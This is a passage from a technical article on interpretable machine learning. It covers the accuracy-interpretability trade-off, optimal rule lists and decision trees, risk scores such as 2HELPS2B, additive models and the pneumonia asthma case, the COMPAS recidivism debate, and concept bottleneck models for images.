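The analyst also has much less reason to simplify when there are more data. With 100,000 training cases instead of 1,000, the limit in the noisy example falls from 6.8 points to 0.6. The simpler model's measured accuracy is 1.8 points lower whether luck or clerical error flipped the borrowers' outcomes. That is the true gap if the cause was luck, but if clerks recorded the wrong outcomes, the simpler model is 3 points worse at predicting what actually happened.

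Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. Complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which have little noise in the sense that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin contrasts these tasks with an attempt to predict manhole fires in New York from dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression on that problem. The readable model also let power engineers point out problems in the data, which improved the system's overall accuracy.

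### When readability costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, offer a more general theory that allows for a trade-off but does not always predict one. They assume that someone has marked each model in a class as interpretable or not, without looking at the training data, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. They then ask what happens when training may choose only from the interpretable models.

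A trained model's expected error can be divided into *approximation error*, the error of the best model in the class, and *estimation error*, the extra error from having to choose a model with limited data. This is similar to Shmueli's separation of bias from variance. Restricting the class to interpretable models can never reduce approximation error but often reduces estimation error, so it lowers expected accuracy only if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls.

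Suppose the best opaque model would be wrong 20% of the time and the best readable one 22%. With 500 training cases, estimation error might add 6 points to the opaque model's error rate and 2 to the readable model's, so the readable model would be more accurate, with an error rate of 24% against 26%. Estimation error often shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so with 50,000 cases it might add only 0.6 and 0.2 points. The opaque model's error rate would then be 20.6%, lower than the readable model's 22.2%.

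Low noise can favour the opaque model even more. If the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases, rather than to the square root of that number. A readable class that cannot get close to zero error does not get this benefit.

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. They treat the Rashomon result as the case in which restricting the choice to readable models adds little approximation error compared with the estimation error it removes. The two theories are therefore compatible, and the remaining dispute is about how often that case occurs in practice.

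Readable models can also be harder for a computer to learn. For example, a rule might approve a loan if the applicant meets all the conditions on any one of three lists. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always learn an accurate rule in this form, even when one exists. A computer can efficiently learn an equivalent rule made of many three-way "or" conditions that must all hold, but with 20 yes-or-no features there are up to 64,000 such conditions to consider. A readable model that is just as accurate therefore exists, but the builder may be unable to find it.

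### The FICO challenge and small differences

The best-known practical test of the no-trade-off claim was a 2018 contest that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, helped to run. Teams used data on about 10,000 applicants to predict whether borrowers with a home-equity credit line would fall seriously behind on payments. The organisers asked teams to build a black box and explain it, but Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a fully readable model instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that the methods the team tried, from deep neural networks to classical statistical models, differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

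The result fits the theory, since FICO was among the noisier datasets that Semenova and colleagues examined and had a comparatively large Rashomon set. But it takes many test cases to tell whether a difference of less than a point is real.

Suppose a lender tests an opaque and a readable model on the same 2,000 applicants. The opaque model alone is right on 100 of them and the readable model alone on 90. On the other 1,810, both are right or both are wrong. The opaque model's advantage is $(100-90)/2{,}000$, or 0.5 percentage points. Only the 190 disagreements affect the comparison, so its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

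$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\sqrt{100 + 90 - \frac{(100-90)^2}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0069$$

or about 0.7 points. If the lender ignored the pairing and both models were right about 73% of the time, the calculation would give a standard error of 1.4 points, twice as large.

The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy lost by using the readable model runs from about −0.9 to 1.9 points, so the lender cannot conclude whether choosing that model reduces accuracy. If the lender decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, the readable model passes. If the limit was 1 point, the lender needs more cases. At the same rate of disagreement between the models, an observed difference of 0.5 points would need about 14,600 cases to be statistically significant. This test accounts for chance in the selection of test applicants. To account for chance in training as well, the lender should retrain both models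 on different divisions of the data.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Much of the evidence on tabular data concerns generalised additive models, or GAMs. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. A GAM replaces each of these products with a curve before adding. For instance, risk can fall steeply with age and then level off. A reader can inspect each curve separately. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features.

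Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. A GAM may still be less accurate than the best opaque model on a particular dataset.

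*GAMI-Net* (2020) shows how much the choice of readable model can affect accuracy. The table below gives prediction errors on three of the paper's small datasets, in scaled units, where lower is better. GAMI-Net is a GAM that fits its curves with neural networks, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that fits them with boosted trees. XGBoost is a popular program for gradient-boosted trees.

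| Dataset | Linear model | GAMI-Net | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| no2 | 6.51 | 4.95 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 4.91 |
| era | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| treasury | 8.97 | 2.19 | 2.51 | 2.42 | 2.49 |

On the treasury data, the linear model's error is more than three times that of any other model in the table, but the GAMs do about as well as the opaque models. This supports Rudin's reply that Breiman saw a trade-off because he considered only linear models and decision trees built without searching for the best tree. The small differences between the GAMs and the opaque models are weaker evidence, since most are within the variation the paper reports. Developers testing their own method may also unintentionally choose comparisons that favour it.

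*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* avoids that problem by testing 16 existing methods on 216 datasets. It includes no opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy a readable model gives up, but it does show which readable models a builder should try first. For predicting quantities, EBMs ranked highest, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to rank. Dataset characteristics such as size or the balance between outcomes did not reliably predict which classifier would perform best, so a builder has to train several.

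In the same study, symbolic regression did relatively worse as datasets grew. Longer training did not help, and the formulas stayed very short, so the likely cause was too strong a preference for simplicity. Dziugaite and colleagues' theory would predict this relative decline, because a restricted class of models benefits less from extra data once its approximation error dominates.

Other comparisons found a modest loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which random forests beat the main transparent model by less than 5 percentage points on average. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than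 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

Such figures can make a substantial loss of accuracy look small. Suppose a trivial rule is wrong in 40% of cases and a complex model in 10%, an improvement of 30 points. A simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong in 13% of cases, so it makes 30% more mistakes than the complex one. Whether this matters depends on how serious the mistakes are.

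### Tabular foundation models

The opaque models in these comparisons are no longer always the strongest available. A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network trained on many other tables. A user gives it a table of cases with known answers, along with the new cases, and it predicts the answers for the new cases without further training. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists recent examples, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2.

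*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized datasets selected from 1,053. In its first comparison of 16 models, recent neural networks did as well as gradient-boosted trees or better, and so did foundation models on small datasets. This counts against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks have not "made a dent" in many noisy problems. It doesn't refute the claim that readable models can compete, because a model can win on most datasets by margins too small to matter. TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another, not by how much. To estimate how much accuracy a readable model would lose, a builder needs the score gaps on datasets like their own.

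Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses a design that lets a person trace a prediction to individual training cases. A loan officer, for example, could check whether the past borrowers behind a prediction resemble the applicant. A lender estimating how much accuracy a scoring table or a GAM gives up should now include a current foundation model among the opaque models it is compared with. If the foundation model wins by more than the lender's chosen margin, the similar accuracy of older methods is no longer good evidence that the readable model loses little accuracy.

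## Building readable models for tables of data

A lender that wants to try a readable model has to choose its form. Rule lists and decision trees sort cases with yes-or-no questions, scoring systems add up a few whole-number points, and additive models add up curves. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests rules and trees for categories that combine in complicated ways. It suggests scoring systems for medicine and criminal justice, where people may want to memorise the model, and additive models for continuous measurements, such as age or blood pressure, if no more than two of them interact at a time.

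### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The first statement that applies to a case decides the prediction, and a default covers cases where none applies. A decision tree instead branches at each question, and each endpoint, or leaf, gives a prediction.

Both become hard to read as they grow, so training has to weigh mistakes against size. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, look for the tree $T$ that minimises

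$$R(T) = \text{error}(T) + \lambda H(T)$$

Here $\text{error}(T)$ is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, $H(T)$ is its number of leaves, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01. A tree with eight leaves and an error of 30% scores 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. A tree with four leaves and an error of 32% scores 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36, so the smaller tree has the better score. With this penalty, an extra leaf improves the score only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point.

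Most programs don't search for the best tree. CART, the standard method since the 1980s, picks the single question that best separates the outcomes, does the same within each branch, and then prunes the result. It never replaces an earlier question with a better one. Suppose borrowers default when they have exactly one of two characteristics, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither characteristic alone helps predict default, so CART has no basis for choosing either as its first question. Yet a tree with four leaves that uses both makes no mistakes. Lin and colleagues also object that a builder who uses such a method cannot tell how far the tree is from the best one.

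There are too many possible decision trees to check every one. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees of up to four levels, according to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). A program that checked a billion a second would need nearly 30,000 years. Finding the best tree is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance of the problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The practical approach is to prove that large groups of trees cannot include the best one and skip those groups.

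### How CORELS and GOSDT shrink the search

CORELS, a program that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, builds rule lists from the top down and charges $\lambda$ for each rule. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, the best list so far scores 0.36, and a partial list of three rules already gets 34% of all training cases wrong. Rules added lower down cannot undo those mistakes, because the first rule that fits a case decides it. Every list that starts with these three rules must therefore score at least 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and CORELS discards them all at once. In general, if a partial list $d$ has $K$ rules, then any list $d'$ that extends it satisfies

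$$R(d') \ge \text{error from the rules in } d + \lambda K$$

Several other shortcuts tighten this bound. If the three rules had got 32.5% of cases wrong, the bound would be 0.355, but a fourth rule would raise it to at least 0.365, so no list that adds to these rules could be the best. A rule that applies to fewer than 1% of the cases cannot reduce errors enough to offset the 0.01 added for each rule. If 50 applicants have identical records and 20 of them defaulted, every list gets at least 20 of them wrong, and CORELS can count those mistakes in advance. It also keeps only the best ordering of any given set of rules.

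When no partial lists remain, the program has proved that its list is the best. Proving this usually takes much longer than finding the list. On records of New York police stops, with $\lambda$ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about a hundredth of a second and needed another 70 seconds to prove it was the best. With $\lambda$ at 0.0025, which allows longer lists, it took about a minute to find the best list and 27 minutes in all. The proof covers only the training data, so another list could still do better on new cases.

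GOSDT, a program by Lin and colleagues, does the same for trees. Each question splits the cases into two groups, and the program can look for the best tree for each group separately. It identifies a group by its members, not by the questions that led to it. Asking whether applicants have a job and then whether they own a home produces the same groups as asking in the opposite order, so GOSDT finds the best tree for each group only once.

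GOSDT also keeps an upper and a lower limit on the best score for each group, where lower scores are better. Suppose a group contains 200 of a lender's 1,000 past applicants, 60 of whom defaulted, and 10 mistakes are unavoidable because some applicants with identical records had different outcomes. A single leaf predicting repayment scores 0.06 for its mistakes plus 0.01 for the leaf, so the best tree scores no more than 0.07. It must score at least 0.02, which is 0.01 for the unavoidable mistakes plus 0.01 for one leaf. If a question splits the group into two parts whose lower limits add up to 0.08, the single leaf is better and GOSDT drops the question. The limits move closer together as GOSDT solves smaller groups, and the search ends when they meet for the full set of applicants.

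GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of cases, but it works best with a small or medium number of features. Continuous measurements such as income are a particular problem, because every gap between two recorded values is a possible cut-off, and each cut-off becomes another yes-or-no feature. Some programs save time by ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut reduced the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

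*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead saves time by first training an opaque set of boosted trees and using it to guess where to search. On two datasets, this version of GOSDT was faster than a commercial tree optimiser and about as accurate on new cases, but its proof of optimality depends on the guesses. Zhang's *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) extends provably optimal trees to predicting quantities and survival times.

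### Listing every near-best tree

The best tree may be unusable for reasons the formula leaves out. For example, it might use information the lender cannot verify. Xin and colleagues therefore wrote TreeFARMS, which finds every tree in the Rashomon set.

TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the best score, then sets a threshold slightly above it. If the best score is 0.36 and the builder allows a margin of 5%, the threshold is 0.378, which narrowly excludes the eight-leaf tree with a score of 0.38. The program then searches again, this time discarding a partial tree only if no completion of it could score under the threshold. Many of the surviving trees share branches, so the program stores each branch once and records which combinations are good enough.

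On one small test problem, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees at random, favouring those that fit well, found 488 different trees in the same time. There can be too many near-best trees to hold in memory. On records of American defendants, with a margin of 15% and $\lambda$ at 0.005, there were about $10^{12}$, though TreeFARMS can still draw samples from them.

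The full list of near-best trees also shows whether a feature matters to the problem or only to one tree. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the most important feature in every near-best tree was how often they already went to bars, though few features are so consistently important. A lender with a million near-best trees could pick the one whose reasons look most respectable, so an auditor should check how the lender chose the tree as well as what it contains.

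### The recidivism rules and COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether American courts need a secret formula such as COMPAS to predict reoffending. They used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. CORELS typically produced a list like this:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
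- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

Across ten test sets, such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The difference is three or four people in a test set of 692, much less than the variation from one test set to the next. A list that used only age and prior offences did about as well. Dressel and Farid independently found a similar result in 2018 using logistic regression on the same two features.

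This is good evidence that COMPAS's secret formula gave Broward County no useful gain in accuracy, but the comparison has weaknesses. CORELS learned from local records of the exact outcome it had to predict, while COMPAS came ready-made. COMPAS also gives scores from 1 to 10, but Angelino and colleagues followed ProPublica in treating every score of 5 or more as a "yes", which ignores the difference between a 5 and a 10.

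The records are in dispute. Matias Barenstein pointed out in 2019 that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate from about 45% to 36%. On the corrected records, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 64% of the time, so an accuracy of 66% on the original records is little evidence of how useful either method is.

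Critics of COMPAS and its vendor, Equivant, also disagree about how complicated it is. Angelino and colleagues object that it requires answers to more than 130 questions, many of them impossible to verify. Equivant said in response to Dressel and Farid that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the other questions assess people's needs. If so, COMPAS is simpler than its critics assumed, but defendants still cannot check the calculation. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) treats this as a possible violation of their right to due process.

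The argument about race is harder to settle. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. It also found that COMPAS appears to depend on age along a curve, whereas ProPublica had assumed a straight line, which could make race look important when it was not.

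None of this shows that either method is fair, since arrest records partly reflect where the police look. Angelino and colleagues accept that their lists may be unfair, but argue that people can at least debate a rule they can read. They also warn against basing policy on the lists, which are not causal and do not account for the different harms of jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous. To weigh those harms, a judge needs to know how high the risk is, but the lists predict only yes or no.

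### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives a probability but keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The user adds up whole-number points $w_j$ for the features $x_j$ that apply, then looks up the total in a table. The table comes from the formula for logistic regression:

$$s = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Parole boards used scoring systems of this kind in the 1920s. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. An 80-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has three points, which corresponds to an estimated stroke risk of 5.9%.

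A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other developers fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients, which can badly distort the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model with coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the model loses half its features and gives the rest equal weight.

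Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding by looking for the best whole numbers from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \times (\text{number of features used})$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not, and every $w_j$ is a whole number, usually between −5 and 5. The first term is the logistic loss, which is largest for confident predictions that turn out wrong.

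The loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped surface, and searching its whole-number points directly is slow. RiskSLIM approximates the surface with flat planes that touch it from below. Standard software can find the best whole-number solution for this approximation, and RiskSLIM then adds another plane at that solution to improve the approximation there. Because the planes never rise above the surface, their lowest point is a lower limit on the smallest possible loss. The smallest loss found so far is an upper limit, and when the two limits meet, the solution is provably optimal.

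The ordinary version of this method stalls because each round is harder than the last. On an artificial problem with 20 features, it got stuck at round 86 and still had a poor answer after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version adds cutting planes during a single search, without solving each approximation completely. It came within 10% of the best score in nine minutes and reached it in just under four hours.

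The proof also helps a builder work out why a model is inaccurate. A builder can add requirements, such as a maximum of five features or a limit on the difference in outcomes between two groups. If the best risk score that meets them is still inaccurate, the builder knows that the cause is the requirements and not the search. In tests of five-feature models on six datasets, RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the datasets, meaning that its predicted risks came closest to the observed frequencies.

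FasterRisk is faster but does not provide the proof. It first finds a few good features and their best fractional coefficients, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten most promising sets at each stage. It then swaps features in and out to collect other models that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's coefficients by various constants before rounding. With a multiplier of 3, the six coefficients above become 4.35, 2.61, 2.49, 1.41, 0.69 and 0.45, which round to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Dividing the total by 3 when calculating the risk table restores the scale. FasterRisk also rounds the coefficients one after another, so that later roundings can offset earlier errors.

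In Liu and colleagues' comparison, FasterRisk finished within minutes, while RiskSLIM hit its 15-minute limit on the FICO credit data for every model with more than one feature. FasterRisk was also more accurate, partly because the multipliers give it more models to choose from.

Choosing among several good scores can be awkward because they may give the same patient different risks, each with a clear but different explanation. Liu and colleagues show two scores for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant. Given one malignant and one benign lesion from the test data, the first score ranks the malignant one higher about 85% of the time and the second about 86%. For a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion that has none of the other listed features, the first score subtracts two points for the shape and gives a risk of 22.8%. The second does not count an oval shape, adds a point for being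 over 45, and gives a risk of 34.6%.

### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

The best-known product of RiskSLIM is in use in hospitals. Critically ill patients can have seizures with no visible signs, which doctors detect by recording the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram, or EEG. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that long recordings are expensive and uncomfortable, and that equipment tied up by one patient is unavailable to another. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a score that predicts from a patient's first recording whether seizures are likely. The name 2HELPS2B is a mnemonic for its six items:

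| Finding | Points |
|---|---:|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second (2 **H**ertz) | 1 |
| Isolated **e**pileptiform discharges (sharp spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, mostly on one side of the brain (**l**ateralised) | 1 |
| Extra fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern ("**p**lus" features) | 1 |
| An earlier **s**eizure | 1 |
| **B**rief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

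The constant $w_0$ is −3, so a patient with a total of 3 has a risk of $1/(1+e^0)$, or 50%. The risk is about 5% for a total of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 73% for 4 and 88% for 5. A doctor can use the total to decide how long to keep recording.

Several later studies have confirmed that the 2HELPS2B score predicts seizures in critically ill patients, according to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. That does not make it a general measure of how ill someone is, but a score printed on a card is easy to use in situations where nobody has tested it. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score is also linked to poor recovery and death, and cautions that the value of such measures for predicting recovery needs careful validation.

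### Additive models and the pneumonia case

Scoring systems treat everyone on the same side of a cut-off alike. A patient's risk doesn't really jump on their 75th birthday, and a generalised additive model can follow the gradual rise:

$$s = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature. A reader can plot each optional pair term, $f_{jk}$, as a coloured grid. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same formula as before turns $s$ into a probability.

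An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, fits these curves with thousands of tiny trees. It begins with a constant prediction and calculates the remaining errors. It then fits a small tree that uses only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. Next it recalculates the errors and does the same with the second feature. After the last feature, it repeats the cycle until the error on held-out cases stops falling. Because each of these trees uses only one feature, the program can add together all the trees for a feature, such as age, into one curve and discard the trees. It then checks which pairs of features would best explain the remaining errors, and fits those in the same way.

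Because each feature contributes separately, a lender can tell an applicant exactly how much their debt or income changed the score. The model as a whole is harder to understand, because few people can add up 40 curves in their heads.

In a well-known example from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a separate program produced readable rules from the same data, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. A hospital that followed this rule would have sent them home. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma had died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

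The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) fitted the same data with an additive model of the kind that EBMs fit. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and anyone could see its asthma term.

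Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts correct such a term by hand. This is better than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because features correlated with asthma would then pick up part of its effect. But the hospital needed to know how often patients with asthma would have died at home, and no correction can recover that from data on how often they died after intensive care. Setting the term to zero, or to a doctor's guess, makes the model safer but not correct. The reader also has to know enough to suspect a misleading term. Doctors caught the asthma term because it contradicted what they had learned, and they might have accepted an equally misleading one that sounded plausible.

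### Adding a neural network to a linear model

Some designers try to keep the readable coefficients of a linear model while using a neural network to capture patterns the linear model would miss. *NIMO* (Xu, Negri and Roth, 2026) starts with linear regression and uses a network to make the features' effects more flexible.

Training both parts together is difficult, because a change in the network alters the best coefficients. For any given state of the network, NIMO calculates the best coefficients with a direct formula from ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Training can then put this formula into the loss and adjust only the network. A variant called adaptive ridge regression repeats the calculation with heavier penalties on coefficients that are already small. This pushes them towards zero, so the final model uses fewer features.

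Xu and colleagues report that the model predicts well and shows the features' effects faithfully. But the more the network changes the coefficients, the harder the model is to follow. Suppose the coefficient for missed payments is 0.5, but the network changes it to 0.2 for one applicant and 0.9 for another. The 0.5 is still a fair summary of applicants in general, but it doesn't explain either decision well. A lender using such a hybrid should report the effect for each applicant and how much of it came from the network, as it would report a residual.

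### Correlated features

All of these models become harder to interpret when features carry the same information. Suppose the number of open accounts, $x_2$, always equals the number of credit cards, $x_1$. The formulas $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ then give every applicant the same score. They are equally accurate and readable, but the last one appears to reward people for having more accounts. Real features are rarely identical, so one formula may fit the data slightly better, and another may fit a new sample better.

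When two features are correlated, a short tree or scoring system tends to use one and drop the other, which can lead readers to think the dropped one is irrelevant. An EBM fits the features in turn and so tends to split the effect between them, which can make both look less important than they are. Correlation also slows the search for a model, and Liu and colleagues blame it in part for RiskSLIM's trouble with the FICO and COMPAS data.

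More training cannot remove the ambiguity, but a builder can decide how to handle it. RiskSLIM lets the builder require that the model use at most one of two features, and the builder can then keep the one that applicants find easier to check. TreeFARMS can show how much a feature's importance varies across all the near-best trees. If it ranges from none to high, the lender can still truthfully tell an applicant that the model used the feature, but should not claim that the feature causes people to default.

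### Unreadable inputs

A short formula is only as readable as its inputs. The rule "if component 7 is above 0.3, refuse the loan" has only one condition, but it doesn't explain the decision if component 7 is a weighted mixture of 200 bank transactions. The same problem arises when an input is a score bought from another company, because the lender's own table may be transparent while most of the decision depends on how that score was calculated.

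Inputs can also be wrong. Angelino and colleagues mention an American pretrial score that officials had miscalculated in serious criminal cases, even though it had only nine factors and a completely public formula. Some inputs are themselves expert judgements. The 2HELPS2B score is easy to add up, but one of its inputs is whether an EEG shows a brief rhythmic discharge. Recognising one takes training, and the score doesn't show how the expert did it.

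*Interpretable Machine Learning* limits these methods to tables in which each column is meaningful on its own, and asks whether an image classifier would be readable just because it used only a few pixels. A four-leaf decision tree that tested the brightness of three pixels would meet every size limit in this section, but nobody could say what it had detected in the image.

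## Making image and sensor models decide through named concepts

A pixel's meaning changes from one image to the next, whereas the missed-payments column in a table of loan applicants means the same thing in every row. The centre pixel may show a bird's wing in one photograph and sky in another, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel even though the bird stays the same. The same is true of the distances that a self-driving car measures with laser pulses.

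People describe a bird by properties such as a yellow belly or black crown. A designer can give a model the same vocabulary by making it estimate these properties first and then decide from the estimates alone.

### From input to concepts to output

Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the *concept bottleneck model*, in 2020. A neural network $g$, the concept encoder, turns the input $x$ into a list of concept values $\hat c$, usually between 0 and 1. A second model $f$, the label predictor, receives only this list and gives the answer:

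$$x \;\to\; \hat c = g(x) \;\to\; \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The label predictor is often a weighted sum, which a person can read like a scoring system. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, give the example of a model that looks for streaks and dots on the skin, two signs that doctors use to recognise melanoma. Suppose its label predictor calculates

$$s = 3\hat c_{\text{streaks}} + 2\hat c_{\text{dots}} - 2.5$$

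and turns $s$ into a probability with the same formula as a scoring system. For one image the encoder gives 0.9 for streaks and 0.1 for dots, so $s$ is 0.4 and the probability of melanoma is 60%. A dermatologist looks at the image, sees that the "streaks" are hairs, and sets that concept to 0. Now $s$ is −2.3 and the probability is 9%.

Such a correction is called a *concept intervention*, and it can also be used to give the model a hint. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model answers. Giving the model this information by editing pixels would be very hard.

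The encoder is still opaque. A reader can see that the model based its decision on streaks, but not what in the input it identified as streaks, much as the 2HELPS2B score doesn't show how an expert recognised a brief discharge.

Each training image needs a label $y$ and a full set of true concepts $c$, and Koh and colleagues' design allows three ways of using them. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from the images, while the label predictor learns separately from the true concepts. In *sequential* training, the developer trains the encoder, freezes it, and then trains the label predictor on the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

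$$L_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda L_c\big(g(x), c\big)$$

where $L_y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_c$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. According to Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, joint training gives the most accurate answers, and independent training gives the most accurate concepts but worse answers. They think sequential training combines the drawbacks of both.

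Checking every concept may take a person as long as doing the whole job. Skirzyński's team therefore measures the work a model saves as the share of cases it decides, minus the average share of concepts that a person must check. In one of their test problems, the model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid from 27 concepts, each of which is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. If the encoder gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects a valid board with probability $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or 24%. If the model could decide 90% of boards after a person had checked an average of two concepts on each, it would save $0.90 - 2/27$, or 83% of the work.

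### Where the concepts come from

Experts can label the concepts by hand, but a task with 50 concepts costs about 50 times as much to label as a task with one. The most popular dataset, CUB-200, has 11,788 photographs of birds and 312 attributes, or nearly 3.7 million labels. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks used it. They also found at least one problem in each of the ten most common datasets, such as annotators' errors, subjective concepts or missing values. In CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, some findings are marked "not mentioned", but the patient may still have had them.

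Another method is to ask a language model for a list of relevant concepts, then have a model trained on both images and text label which ones appear in each picture. This takes little human labour, but the labels include the second model's mistakes. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. Random mistakes can cancel out over many images. But if the labelling model reports clouds whenever it reports sky, the encoder learns a "clouds" concept that detects sky. The method also requires concepts that words can express and a labelling model with knowledge of the field, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers unrealistic for highly specialised tasks.

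Developers can also borrow concept labels from another dataset. A detector of stripes trained on photographs of shirts may work badly on fish, even though "striped" means the same for both. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting error, and this limit rises as the two sets of images become easier to tell apart. A developer can estimate how easy they are to tell apart by training a simple classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. The more accurate the classifier is, the less reliable the borrowed concepts are likely to be.

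When concept labels are machine-made or borrowed, developers often take an already trained network and add a small layer that converts its internal activity into concepts. Researchers call this a post-hoc concept bottleneck because developers add the layer after training, but the new model's answers do pass through the concepts.

Concepts can also come from the trained network itself. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Nobody has to label concepts in advance, but the name is a guess that needs testing, and the features may not be ones that a doctor would use. Most of this work concerns language models.

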